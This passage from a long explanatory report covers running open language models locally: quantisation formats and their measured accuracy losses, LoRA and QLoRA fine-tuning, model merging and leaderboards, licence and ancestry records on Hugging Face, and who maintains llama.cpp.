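Q4_K_M cuts the file by 69 per cent and lowers the maths score by 0.2 points, about three problems out of 1,319. The standard error is 1.15 points, so that drop could easily be chance, as could the slight gains at 5 and 6 bits. The fall to 68.3 with Q3_K_S is several times larger than chance would explain. Everyday reasoning scores barely changed in any format. Maths scores fell far more, perhaps because one wrong step spoils a whole calculation. Kurt prefers Q4_K_S to Q4_K_M because it is 218 MiB smaller and averages 0.02 points higher, though a lead that small is meaningless.

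Kurt also timed each version on a 96-core server, but smaller files weren't always faster. Q6_K ran faster than the smaller Q4_K_M, for instance, so these timings are a poor guide to speed on a home computer.

The maths scores in the table come from lenient marking, which takes the final number from whatever the model wrote. Kurt's appendix also gives strict scores, which require the answer in a set form. The original scored 24.6 per cent under strict marking, Q4_K_M scored 14.5, and Q5_0, an older 5-bit format, scored 37.7. Quantisation evidently changed how the model laid out its answers, even where the answers stayed correct. This wouldn't matter to a person reading the reply, but a program that expects a fixed layout might fail.

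Larger models tend to lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to fewer bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B went from 95.3 per cent accuracy to 92.1 at 4 bits, while its memory use fell from 148 GB to 54 GB. The 8-bit version scored only 65.1 per cent. Rounding to 8 bits loses less information than rounding to 4, so the fault probably lay in the particular 8-bit method or its software. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a test in which a 14B model stayed at 89 per cent on GSM8K when going from 5-bit to 3-bit K-quants, while a 1.5B model fell from 59.1 to 46.5.

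A quantised model's average score can stay almost the same when its answers change, because some improve and others get worse. According to research that Singh and colleagues cite, Llama-2-70B changed its answer to 3 to 8 per cent of test questions at 4 bits. In Japanese, quantised models scored 1.7 per cent lower on automatic tests, but human judges who compared replies to realistic prompts put the drop at 16 per cent.

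### Why perplexity misleads

People who make and compare formats rely mostly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a test text. At each position the model gives some probability *p* to the token that really comes next. Over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*)

Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. Its perplexity over the two tokens is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

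In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, Kawrakow defended perplexity on the grounds that ordinary benchmarks are less sensitive to quantisation errors and take much longer to run. Kurt's data support the point about sensitivity. Perplexity rose from 7.32 for the original to 7.35 with Q6_K, 7.56 with Q4_K_M and 8.96 with Q3_K_S, while the test scores fluctuated. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text, which is mostly common words. It rises when a model gets worse, without showing which ability has suffered or whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

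The usual test text, WikiText-2, comes from Wikipedia articles. Qwen's documentation warns that WikiText-2 isn't a good test for instruction-tuned models and recommends text closer to the intended use. Some of the importance matrices in llama.cpp's published comparisons were also made from Wikitext, which may make the results look better than they should. llama.cpp can instead compare a compressed model with the original token by token, for example by counting how often both rank the same token first, so that gains on some tokens don't cancel losses on others.

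Singh and colleagues showed in October 2026 how much perplexity can miss. They tested 27 quantised models with 0.35B to 14B parameters, each at several levels of compression, on 429 rare English words. One prompt asked for three sentences containing a given word, and another asked for its definition. A program checked the definitions against lists of about seven acceptable synonyms or phrases per word. Two other language models, which weren't told how compressed each model was, also graded all 98,409 definitions, and their grades showed losses of about the same size as the program's check.

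With Q4_K_M, every model with at least 1 billion parameters kept the definitions it had got right before. With Q2_K, three models produced almost nothing usable, although Ollama's official library offered them for download without a warning. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67 per cent of their correct definitions, though most still used the words. Most models with more than 3 billion parameters lost little, but Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, lost 43 per cent.

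The uncompressed Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its compressed Q2_K version replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". The compressed version lost 44 per cent of its definitions but only 2 per cent of its ability to include the words in sentences.

Including a word is the easier task because the prompt supplies it, and the researchers didn't score whether the sentences made sense, so the gap between the two tasks proves little by itself. A second comparison is more convincing because it keeps the task the same. When Granite had to define 100 common words, it lost 12 per cent, which could have been chance. Very few people need to compress a 1B model this far, since Q2_K saves only about 0.2 GB over Q4_K_M at that size. But someone trying to fit a model onto a phone could get fluent answers with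 no sign that the model had lost the knowledge behind them.

Perplexity rose by 48 per cent in the Q2_K version of Granite and by 45 per cent in the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-7B, which lost under 4 per cent of its definitions. Across the nine compressed models with both measurements, larger rises in perplexity almost always came with larger losses. Perplexity could therefore be used to rank the models roughly by damage, but not to estimate how much each had forgotten.

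### Formats from pull requests

These formats developed more through pull requests, which are code changes proposed and discussed on GitHub before a project accepts them, than through research papers. On 29 April 2023 Kawrakow, posting as ikawrakow (2023), suggested grouping weights into super-blocks of 128, with one uncompressed scale for the whole block and a compressed scale for every eight weights. The method looked most promising at 2 and 3 bits, but it also beat the 4-bit formats of the time. QLoRA, a research paper on memory-efficient fine-tuning, used a similar way of compressing scales the following month.

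The version that llama.cpp adopted has 256 weights per super-block. Kawrakow's notes describe the trial and error behind it. On Kawrakow's graphics card, the 3-bit format was at first about 50 per cent slower than Q4_0, and several rewrites cut the gap to about 10 per cent. Kawrakow concluded that the order in which the program read memory affected speed more than the amount of calculation did. The first 2-bit version had a bug that Kawrakow missed because a 7B model's replies to a few prompts "looked perfectly reasonable". The bug became apparent only when larger models wrote nonsense.

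This way of working produced useful formats quickly but left little explanation of them. Levine and colleagues, who implemented 21 formats for web browsers, write that the reasons behind the K-quant design were "never explicitly laid out". They describe the blocks inside K-quants as having no offset, but those in Q4_K do have one. I-quants draw on an academic method called QuIP#, and llama.cpp's conversion tools incorporate techniques from two others, GPTQ and AWQ.

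Users do much of the testing after release. *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF* offers one enormous model in sizes from 544 GiB, at 4.5 bits per weight, down to 219 GiB, at 1.8 bits. According to its page, a user called Fernanda24 tested the 388 GiB version, at 3.2 bits, and it scored 77.3 per cent on a programming benchmark. The score is good evidence that the file works, but it doesn't show how much the compression reduced the model's performance, because there is no score for the 4.5-bit version under the same conditions.

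### A larger model or more bits

Users also disagree about whether a fixed amount of memory is better used for a larger model with fewer bits per weight or a smaller model with more bits per weight.

García-Carrasco and colleagues' results favour a larger model at 4 bits over a smaller one at 16 bits. They gave local models 15 tasks involving transport data, such as cleaning timetables and calculating distances, with five attempts at each. A 9B model at 4 bits succeeded in 60 of its 75 attempts (80 per cent) and needed about 6.5 GB of memory. It was more accurate and faster than a 4B model at 16 bits, and used less memory. The advantage in accuracy is less certain than the other two, because a 4-bit version of the 4B model succeeded in 58 attempts, only two fewer than the 9B model.

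*Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) reaches a similar result for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and so fill the key-value cache. A 4B model at 4 bits beat a 1.7B model at 8 bits, even though the smaller model could write 18,000 tokens of working and the larger one only 10,000. When total memory is below about 10 GB, the paper recommends using it for a more capable model before allowing longer working. Above that, longer working helps more.

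The advantage is much less clear at 2 or 3 bits. In the rare-word study, Qwen2.5-7B in Q2_K and Qwen2.5-1.5B at 16 bits each take about 3 GB, and each defined 87 per cent of the words. Qwen2.5-3B in a 3-bit format defined 47 per cent, while the uncompressed 0.5B model, a smaller file, defined 68 per cent. Definitions are a narrow test, and the 7B model would very likely do better at most other work. Singh and colleagues also cite a study of 293 quantised configurations of Qwen3 and Llama 3, which found a sudden change at 2 bits, where models below about 2B collapsed on every kind of task. Models of 4B and above could still recall and apply knowledge if converted carefully, but reasoning depended more on precision.

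*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) makes the strongest case for using very few bits. It estimates that the best choice within an 8 GB limit is 2 bits per weight with evenly spaced values, or 1 bit when a clustering method chooses the values. These estimates are for models trained with quantisation in mind, so they don't apply to ordinary models converted after training.

Default downloads can differ in precision, which makes it harder for users to compare model sizes themselves. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* notes that its two smallest Qwen models came in Q8_0 and the rest in Q4_K_M, so the comparison between those two groups mixed the effects of size and precision. The owner of a 24 GB card can choose between a 27B model in Q4_K_M, at 16.5 GB, and a 70B model at about 2.4 bits, at 21 GB, but none of these studies tested that pair.

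## How hobbyists retrain and combine models

To change how a model writes or what it can do, hobbyists fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. Some want a model that replies in Korean or reads handwriting better, while others want one that writes a particular style of fiction or no longer refuses requests. Hobbyists can also merge several fine-tuned models into one without further training.

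### From examples to a finished model

Retraining a model starts with collecting examples, each of which usually pairs a request with the reply the model should give. Few people write thousands of these by hand, so they often use a larger model to generate them. Stanford researchers set the pattern in March 2023 with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The method is cheap, but the small model also picks up the larger one's mistakes and tendencies.

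Hobbyists publish these datasets for others to use. Lee and colleagues describe one member of r/LocalLLaMA who released a dataset meant to pass on a large model's knowledge but did not release a model trained on it. Another member posted a collection of reasoning examples taken from a large model's output and got many grateful replies.

The examples then need the right format. A chat model uses a template in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. If the training examples use different markers, the model learns a layout that the chat program won't use later. Many models come with the correct template, but according to *When Models Meet Users*, many online tutorials still use their own. One person trying to fine-tune Llama 3.1 couldn't tell which of several formats to follow.

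During training, the model predicts each token of the example reply, and the program computes the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. (Perplexity is the exponential of the same average.) The program then changes each trainable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next few examples. It usually goes through the whole dataset one to three times. With too many passes, the model starts to memorise the examples.

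The trainer can detect this by holding back some examples and measuring the loss on them. If that loss rises while the loss on the training examples keeps falling, the model is memorising. A low loss doesn't guarantee good replies, so it also helps to give the old and new models the same requests and compare their answers. Other members of r/LocalLLaMA often did this checking for the author, pointing out cherry-picked benchmarks and reporting their own tests that highly praised models had failed.

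### LoRA and QLoRA

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight and needs memory for much more than the weights. A common set-up uses 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for the direction to change it, and eight for two running averages that steady the process. An 8B model would need 96 GB, four times the memory of a 24 GB graphics card.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix *W* that the user wants to adapt, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses:

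W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank, *r*, is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α is a constant that scales the add-on. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096, so each contains 65,536 numbers. LoRA therefore trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 128 weights in *W*.

Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a 4,096 × 4,096 table of changes, but every row is a mixture of the same 16 rows. LoRA therefore relies on the new task needing only a fairly simple change to the model. Training starts with *B* set to zero, so the model is initially unchanged. With α at 32 and *r* at 16, LoRA adds twice the product of *B* and *A* to the original weights.

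Using rank 16 on all the main matrices of Llama-3.1-8B means training about 42 million numbers, half a per cent of the model's size. The result, called an adapter, is a file of about 84 MB that people can share separately and load alongside the original model. They can also permanently add the adapter's changes to the model's weights, which produces an ordinary model that runs at the original speed.

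LoRA still has to keep the fixed weights in memory, which takes 16 GB for an 8B model at two bytes per weight. QLoRA, from 2023, stores each weight in four bits, which reduces this to between 4 and 5 GB. With QLoRA, even a 27B model leaves room on a 24 GB card for the adapter and fairly short training examples.

QLoRA trains only *B* and *A*, at higher precision, and leaves the 4-bit weights unchanged. Each training step would change a weight by far less than the gap between two neighbouring 4-bit values, so rounding would erase the change. The program converts each block of 4-bit weights back into ordinary numbers when it needs them. Because the adapter is trained with the rounded weights, anyone who later adds it to the unrounded original gets a slightly different model from the one they trained, and should test it again.

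Some people follow this with preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply in each pair marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, using the starting model as a reference to keep the new one from drifting too far. Preference tuning suits qualities such as tone, which are easier to recognise than to write rules for. Hobbyists often include the method in a model's name, as in WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2.

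### Where fine-tuning goes wrong

LoRA made fine-tuning affordable, but people still struggle with it. *When Models Meet Users* sorted 662 Hugging Face discussion threads about 38 popular models by topic. Fine-tuning came up in 49 of them, and in about a fifth of those the user asked for help with the basic process. The topic was most common for small models. It made up 25 per cent of the discussion labels for Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, but 4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, presumably because few people can train a model that large.

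Some problems came from the training methods that need less computing power. One user trained an adapter on Chinese examples for Florence-2, a small Microsoft model that describes images. The model learned to reply in Chinese, but none of its answers were right. Another user couldn't get LoRA to work with the image-reading model Idefics-8B because of a software conflict. People whose training went smoothly had less reason to post, so these threads are more useful for learning what goes wrong than for estimating how often problems occur.

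### One person's experiment

A promising experiment can also stop for lack of computing power, which other members of r/LocalLLaMA sometimes supplied. Lee and colleagues describe WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model that one member posted along with a new training method. Its name combines those of two earlier fine-tuned models, WizardLM and Vicuna. The member couldn't afford to train larger versions and hadn't made quantised files for people with weaker computers.

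Commenters soon asked for models of other sizes trained with the same method. Several members then used their own computing power to train versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them in various quantised formats. Nobody organised this work, but the author had published enough for others to repeat the method, and it was obvious which versions were missing.

Lee and colleagues found other projects that grew in the same way. When one member compared a model at different levels of quantisation, others added their own results for 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit versions. In another case, members complained that nobody could properly test programs that look up documents for a model, and the discussion led one of them to build AutoRAG, a toolkit that helps with such tests.

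These cases probably make collaboration look more reliable than it is. The study favoured busy threads, so it would have missed most experiments that nobody picked up. It shows how volunteers come to help with a project, but not how often projects get help.

### Merging models without training

Merging is cheaper still, since it only needs arithmetic on weights that already exist. The simplest merge is a weighted average. With equal shares, each weight in the new model is halfway between the matching weights in the two originals:

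W_merged = 0.5 × W₁ + 0.5 × W₂

A more flexible method starts from the parent model, *W₀*, and looks at what each fine-tune changed. The difference is a task vector:

Δᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

The merge adds these changes back to the parent, with a factor αᵢ for each fine-tune and a factor λ for the total:

W_merged = W₀ + λ(α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + αₙΔₙ)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the parent, 0.56 in one fine-tune and 0.52 in another. The task vectors are 0.06 and 0.02. With λ at 1, adding half of each gives 0.54, the same as the plain average, while adding both in full gives 0.58. A negative factor removes a change. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes researchers who trained a model on toxic text and then subtracted its task vector from the original, which made the original less toxic.

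The formula also shows how merges can fail. If the second fine-tune had lowered the weight to 0.44, the two changes would cancel out and the merge would lose both. A method called TIES is designed to avoid this. It discards the smallest changes, checks whether the rest mostly raise or lower each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction.

Averaging two models works only if weights in the same position do the same job in both. Two models trained separately from scratch can learn the same skill but store it in different places, so the average mixes unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from the same parent mostly keep its arrangement, which, as Crisostomi explains, is partly why simple averages of them often work. Models with different designs may not even have matrices of the same size.

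MergeKit, an open-source program, made merging models easy. The user lists the models and their shares in a short text file. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues explain in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) that the program loads only the parts of the models it needs at each step, so a merge can run on a laptop without a graphics card. MergeKit can also stack layers from different models to make a larger one, which hobbyists call a frankenmerge. Goliath-120b is a well-known example.

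Goddard and colleagues tested merging on two models derived from Llama 2 7B: Meta's chat model and Meditron, which was trained further on medical text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three medical tests and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Test | Llama 2 chat | Meditron | Average of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| USMLE (US medical licensing exam) | 35.9 | 38.4 | 39.1 |
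| MedMCQA | 35.5 | 24.1 | 36.7 |
| PubMedQA | 73.4 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 33.1 | 48.4 |

The plain average beat both parents on all four tests, though some gains are small and the paper gives no margins of error. Meditron's MedMCQA score is about what guessing would get with four options, so Meditron had probably lost some of its ability to handle such questions, and the merge recovered it. A merge made with another method scored 36.4 on the licensing exam, below Meditron, although the paper says all the merges beat Meditron on the medical tests.

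In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) ran a test closer to what hobbyists do. They took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected 12 public fine-tunes of each, merged random selections and ran 16 standard benchmarks. With the task-vector formula, only about half of the two-model merges beat the parent model. All the merges of six or more did, but only slightly. Merging all 12 raised the average score by about one percentage point.

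TIES, a more elaborate method, gained even less, and two others that reshape the combined changes made the models worse, by averages of 2.4 and 5.4 points when merging all 12. Hitit and colleagues think these two methods moved the weights too far from the parent.

They also say that merges usually beat the best single fine-tune, but their figures contradict this comparison. In their table, nine of the 12 individual fine-tunes of Qwen3 4B score higher than the one they treat as the best. The comparison with the parent models doesn't have this problem.

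### Leaderboards and downloads

Even a gain of one point could matter on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which for a time ranked models by their average score on six public tests. Merging takes so little computing power that hobbyists could make many merges and see which scored highest. Merges were common on the leaderboard in 2024, and Crisostomi puts their share of its models at roughly 30 per cent.

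Some people automated merging. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* describes a program by Maxime Labonne that picked two of the top 20 models at random and merged them. Many of the candidates were already closely related. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), a paper on merging, includes a merge of NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus, both of which came from Beagle14-7B.

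High leaderboard scores are weak evidence that a merged model is better. If people make enough merges, some will score well by luck, and the leaderboard ranked those near the top. If a parent model was trained on the test questions, every model made from it could also inherit that advantage.

At one point the leaderboard hid merges by default, as it did flagged and deleted models. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369, who owned several highly ranked merges, complained that this made merges look suspect. Grouping merges with flagged models was unfair to people who had labelled their work honestly, but anyone looking for distinct models had good reason to filter out dozens of near-copies.

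Merges were never as prominent in downloads as on the leaderboard. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they accounted for 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2023, 1.4 per cent in 2024 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. Their share of downloads had already fallen by the time they filled the leaderboard. The figures cover only the most downloaded models and include image generators, so they may miss many small language-model merges. Over the same period, the share of downloads for models made with LoRA and similar methods rose from 6.1 to 8.8 per cent.

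People still merge models. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports about 96,000 downloads for a set of merged models by April 2026, roughly two thirds of them through copies that other people had converted. The paper compares this with reasoning models from major labs. This comparison is exaggerated, since a single popular Llama model has tens of millions of downloads. Large developers also merge models in-house, for example by averaging several training runs of the same model, but these don't appear as merges in the download figures.

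### Family trees with missing parents

People fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, then merge the results, so a model can have a long ancestry. Hugging Face lets uploaders record a model's parent in a tag. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models of all kinds. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had children. A few families went back nearly 40 generations.

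Laufer and colleagues looked at 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the licence differed in 15 per cent of them. The child's licence was usually the looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids some uses and requires anyone who shares an adapted model to pass on the terms. Yet when descendants of Gemma models had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules.

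Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal trouble. Carelessness or training tools that fill in a licence automatically could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, an uploader can't cancel Google's terms by choosing another label, so someone who relies on the label may unknowingly break a licence.

The language labels on original models tend to list many languages, while those on their descendants list only a few, most often English. Uploaders choose these labels, so a fine-tune labelled as English may still answer in French. But if its training examples were all in English, nobody may have checked whether its French got worse.

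Fine-tuned models also tend to have less documentation. Their description pages, known as model cards, are on average about half as long as those of their parent models, and about 30 per cent of adapted models have cards labelled as automatically generated. Yet users seem to prefer well-documented models. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), the length of the documentation predicted a model's popularity better than any other feature. Longer cards don't necessarily attract users, though, since well-known developers tend to write more and already have an audience.

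Sources disagree on how many models have a card. Laufer and colleagues downloaded 1.25 million cards, which means 67 per cent of models had one. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) say in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that more than 60 per cent have none, but they take that figure from earlier studies. Laufer and colleagues' figure is more convincing because it comes from a direct count.

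The bigger gap is in records of ancestry. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face have a parent listed. Developers trained some of the rest from scratch, but many are adaptations whose makers didn't fill in the parent tag. The family trees are incomplete as a result, and so are the counts of adapted models by Lambert and Brand, which rely on the same tag. A hobbyist who downloads an unlabelled merge may be unable to find out which licences apply to it or what data its ancestors were trained on. Horwitz and colleagues want researchers to develop tools that identify a model's parents from its weights.

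### Whether to fine-tune at all

Fine-tuning usually doesn't make a model better in general. Of the 48 public fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues tested, only 12 beat their parent on the 16 benchmarks, and the average fine-tune scored 1.1 points lower. The benchmarks mostly cover general knowledge and reasoning, so a model trained to write horror stories could write them very well and still lose points. But someone who wants a more capable model and picks a fine-tune at random is more likely to get a worse one. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the training data is harmless.

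Switching to a newer model is usually a better way to get more general ability. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the best local model's success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. That rise partly reflects a larger model and isn't directly comparable with the gains from merging, but it is much larger than the one percentage point gained by merging.

New releases also make old fine-tunes obsolete. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so its owner has to retrain it to use it with a new model. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that users of open models keep switching to the latest one. The training examples can be reused with any later model, so a good dataset may be worth more to other hobbyists than the model its author trained on it.

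Improving the prompt is the easiest thing to try. *When Models Meet Users* recommends working on prompts, or using LoRA, before moving to a larger model. One user in that study complained of answers as short as "28 Kilometer", but their template contained only some background text and the question. Asking for a full sentence would probably have fixed that without any training. However, the advice is based on users' complaints rather than an experiment, and none of these studies compared a well-prompted model, a fine-tuned model and a newer model on the same task.

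Fine-tuning makes most sense for a narrow job that a small model will do many times, when the person has more good examples than fit in a prompt. It can teach a fixed layout or a consistent style, and it can replace a long set of instructions. An 8B model takes about 2.4 seconds to read 2,000 tokens of instructions at the 822 tokens per second listed in llama.cpp's documentation, although a runtime can often cache them to avoid rereading them.

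Fine-tuning can also help with a language that a model handles badly. One user in *When Models Meet Users* wanted to train Llama 3.1 on Korean examples because its instruction-tuned version didn't officially support the language. That was reasonable if no better Korean model would run on the user's computer, but a newer model with Korean support would have saved the work. Before training, a user can try 50 typical requests on the current model with a careful prompt, then on the newest model that fits in memory. If both fail, the user can correct the answers, use them as the first training examples, and test the result on new requests.

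## Who converts, hosts and maintains what others run

A new model often won't run on a home computer on the day its developer releases it. llama.cpp may need new code for the model's design. Someone then has to convert and quantise the weights and upload the result before others can load the model with one command. The developer usually does little of this work. Volunteers do much of it, alongside a small team of paid maintainers and some companies that want local models to run well on their products.

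### From release to one command

A runtime needs both the weights and code that specifies which calculations to do with them. Many releases, including almost all fine-tunes, reuse an existing design and need no new code. For a new design, a programmer has to write the calculations for llama.cpp and give its conversion script rules that match the developer's name for each matrix to llama.cpp's name. The programmer then checks the results against the original software, usually Transformers, a Hugging Face library that Willison says most language model releases use.

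The model also has to run on different makes of hardware. Under llama.cpp's guidelines, contributors should start with the CPU, the computer's main processor, unless they have a good reason to do more. If the model uses a new operation, it may run slowly on a graphics card until someone writes a fast version of that operation for that kind of card.

Some model developers arrange support before release. ggml-org, the group behind llama.cpp, credits Nvidia with helping to add OpenAI's gpt-oss. But a core contributor, writing on Hugging Face's site (2026), describes non-disclosure agreements, discussions spread over several channels, and delays. In other cases, volunteers start only once the weights are public. In 2026, two rival pull requests for GLM 5.3 Flash were both under review, and at least one user ran the model from unfinished code rather than wait.

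Once the code exists, anyone can run the conversion script, which usually writes a 16-bit GGUF file. A second command quantises that file, and regular converters often upload a dozen or more sizes of each model to Hugging Face. SitePoint names two well-known converters, TheBloke and bartowski, and warns that community conversions sometimes come days or weeks after the original model. TheBloke converted thousands of models before stopping early in 2024, and others took over without any obligation to do so.

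A faulty conversion may produce no error message. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the first GGUF copies split text into tokens slightly differently from the original model, which made some answers worse. llama.cpp's developers corrected the problem about a week and a half later. Uploaders then had to remake their files, and users still had the fault until they downloaded a new copy or repaired the old one.

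A model can also be given the wrong chat template, which formats conversations in a way it wasn't trained on. The error may be in the developer's release, the converted file, or a program that substitutes its own template. In March 2026 Gerganov, llama.cpp's founder, wrote that different parties develop the components between a user's request and the model's answer. He said anyone testing a local model should assume that the set-up is probably "still broken in some subtle way along that chain". Poor results in a first trial are therefore weak evidence against a new model.

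Most newcomers get their models through Ollama or LM Studio. Ollama runs its own registry, where each entry combines a model file with a template and default settings. LM Studio downloads its files from Hugging Face. llama.cpp can also download models from Hugging Face with `-hf`, but Willison notes that its developers had mostly left packaging for casual users to the other two programs.

These programs also determine which model a short name refers to. In early 2025 the command `ollama run deepseek-r1` downloaded a 7B Qwen model, about a hundredth the size of R1, that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Ollama's web page explained the difference, but people who copied the command from elsewhere could easily believe they were running R1 itself.

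### GGUF as a shared standard

llama.cpp's early file formats stored a model's settings as a list of unlabelled numbers. A program had to know what each position meant, so adding a setting could make existing files unreadable. GGUF replaced these formats in August 2023. It gives each setting a name, and programs can read the settings in any order and ignore those they don't recognise.

A GGUF file starts with these settings, known as metadata, which include the model's design, its number of layers, the longest text it can handle, its vocabulary and usually its chat template. The weights follow, so a user needs only one file, whereas a model in the Transformers format comes as a folder of weights, settings and vocabulary files. GGUF also lets the operating system read weights from the disk as the program needs them, which shortens loading.

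Llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio and many phone apps all read GGUF, so one volunteer's upload can serve all their users. But an older program can't run a GGUF file if it lacks code for the model's design or quantisation method, though it can skip unfamiliar settings. Kawrakow, who designed the K-quants, now develops a separate version of llama.cpp called ik_llama.cpp. Files that use some of its newer quantisation types are valid GGUF, but the main program can't run them.

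### Who maintains llama.cpp

In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, published in August 2026, Lee, Li and Widder studied all 7,681 changes merged into llama.cpp from March 2023 to March 2026, about seven a day. They worked out which part of the program each change affected from the files it edited. They identified contributors' employers from ggml-org membership, email addresses and the employers listed on GitHub profiles.

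Individuals made about 65 per cent of the changes in the project's first quarters and about 30 per cent by 2026, as the core team and company employees took larger shares. These are percentages, so individuals may still be contributing as many changes as before. A one-line correction counts the same as months of work.

By March 2026 llama.cpp could run 104 families of models, though the models' makers had done little of the work. In at least half of the 69 families with five or more merged changes, the model's own maker contributed none of them. Overall, makers did 6.7 per cent of the work on model support, llama.cpp's core team did 34.4 per cent, and people whose employers the researchers couldn't identify did 30.2 per cent.

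Some of those unidentified people may have worked for model makers, so 6.7 per cent is probably too low. Even if all of them did, the makers' share would be about 37 per cent. Only seven companies contributed changes to the code that supports their own models: Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Liquid AI, Tencent and Google. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which make some of the most popular local models, are not on the list.

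The companies that contributed more than two changes had a particular interest in llama.cpp. IBM has an employee in ggml-org who works on its Granite models and its mainframes. Liquid AI makes very small models for phones and laptops and recommends llama.cpp for running them. A company that makes money from hosted models has less reason to help, especially when volunteers will probably do the work anyway.

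The code for each type of hardware has had a median of 40 changes, compared with five for each model family, counting everyone's changes, including those by volunteers and the core team. Hardware code therefore needs far more work than model support. Lee, Li and Widder attribute the 40 changes to hardware vendors and contrast them with the model makers' median of zero, but these figures don't show that hardware companies do a larger share of their own work than model makers do.

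Five changes per family is a small burden, but new designs keep arriving. Chinese companies account for 36 of the designs that llama.cpp supports, twice as many as the big American technology companies, and they added 16 in the six months to March 2026. Someone also has to review each change. Gerganov said in June that he would use his own local model much more if he didn't spend so much time on reviews. The project barred AI-written code until mid-2026 and still requires contributors to write their own descriptions of changes, which makes careless submissions easier to spot.

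### The hardware companies' part

By March 2026 llama.cpp had separate code for 17 kinds of hardware. The part for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its graphics cards, had received about 800 changes, compared with about 420 for Apple's equivalent, 280 for Intel's and 130 for Huawei's. Nvidia's engineers wrote a minority of the CUDA changes, and the largest contributor to that code was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a personal capacity.

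AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads, which also make graphics cards, mostly reuse this code. They contributed short files that translate CUDA commands into their own equivalents, so improvements written for Nvidia cards can also benefit theirs. This takes them little work, but they depend on code designed around a competitor's product.

Nvidia has been more active on Vulkan, a shared standard that works on graphics cards from many makers. Its share of llama.cpp's Vulkan changes rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half in 2026. One change used a feature found only on Nvidia cards, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' cards could follow. Lee, Li and Widder see this as Nvidia shaping an open alternative to favour its own hardware.

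Nvidia's share of the changes may have a more innocent explanation. A feature that speeds up Nvidia cards doesn't necessarily slow down others, and AMD or Intel could add similar code for theirs. The paper doesn't measure whether other cards became slower or whether improvements for them waited longer for review. Either would be stronger evidence of harm than Nvidia's share.

### Hugging Face, and then Nvidia

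Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, in June 2023 to support the project, with early funding from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. On 20 February 2026 he and the core team joined Hugging Face as full-time employees. llama.cpp kept its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code.

Lee, Li and Widder argue that this was part of a wider shift of control. Running a model at home frees people from cloud companies, but they still depend on whoever decides where models are easiest to find, how to convert them and which model designs get support first. Hugging Face now hosts most open models and employs llama.cpp's main developers, and llama.cpp downloads models from it by default. The company could influence what people run even if all the code stays open. The researchers want public funding for maintenance and a rule requiring large releases to include conversion scripts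 and tested code for hardware other than Nvidia's.

The first argument for the merger is that start-up funding had paid for the early work but couldn't pay for years of reviews and repairs. In their joint announcement, the two teams also promised closer links between llama.cpp and Transformers, so that adding a new model might eventually take a single click. That would reduce the work volunteers now repeat for each new design. Willison was optimistic because he thought Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

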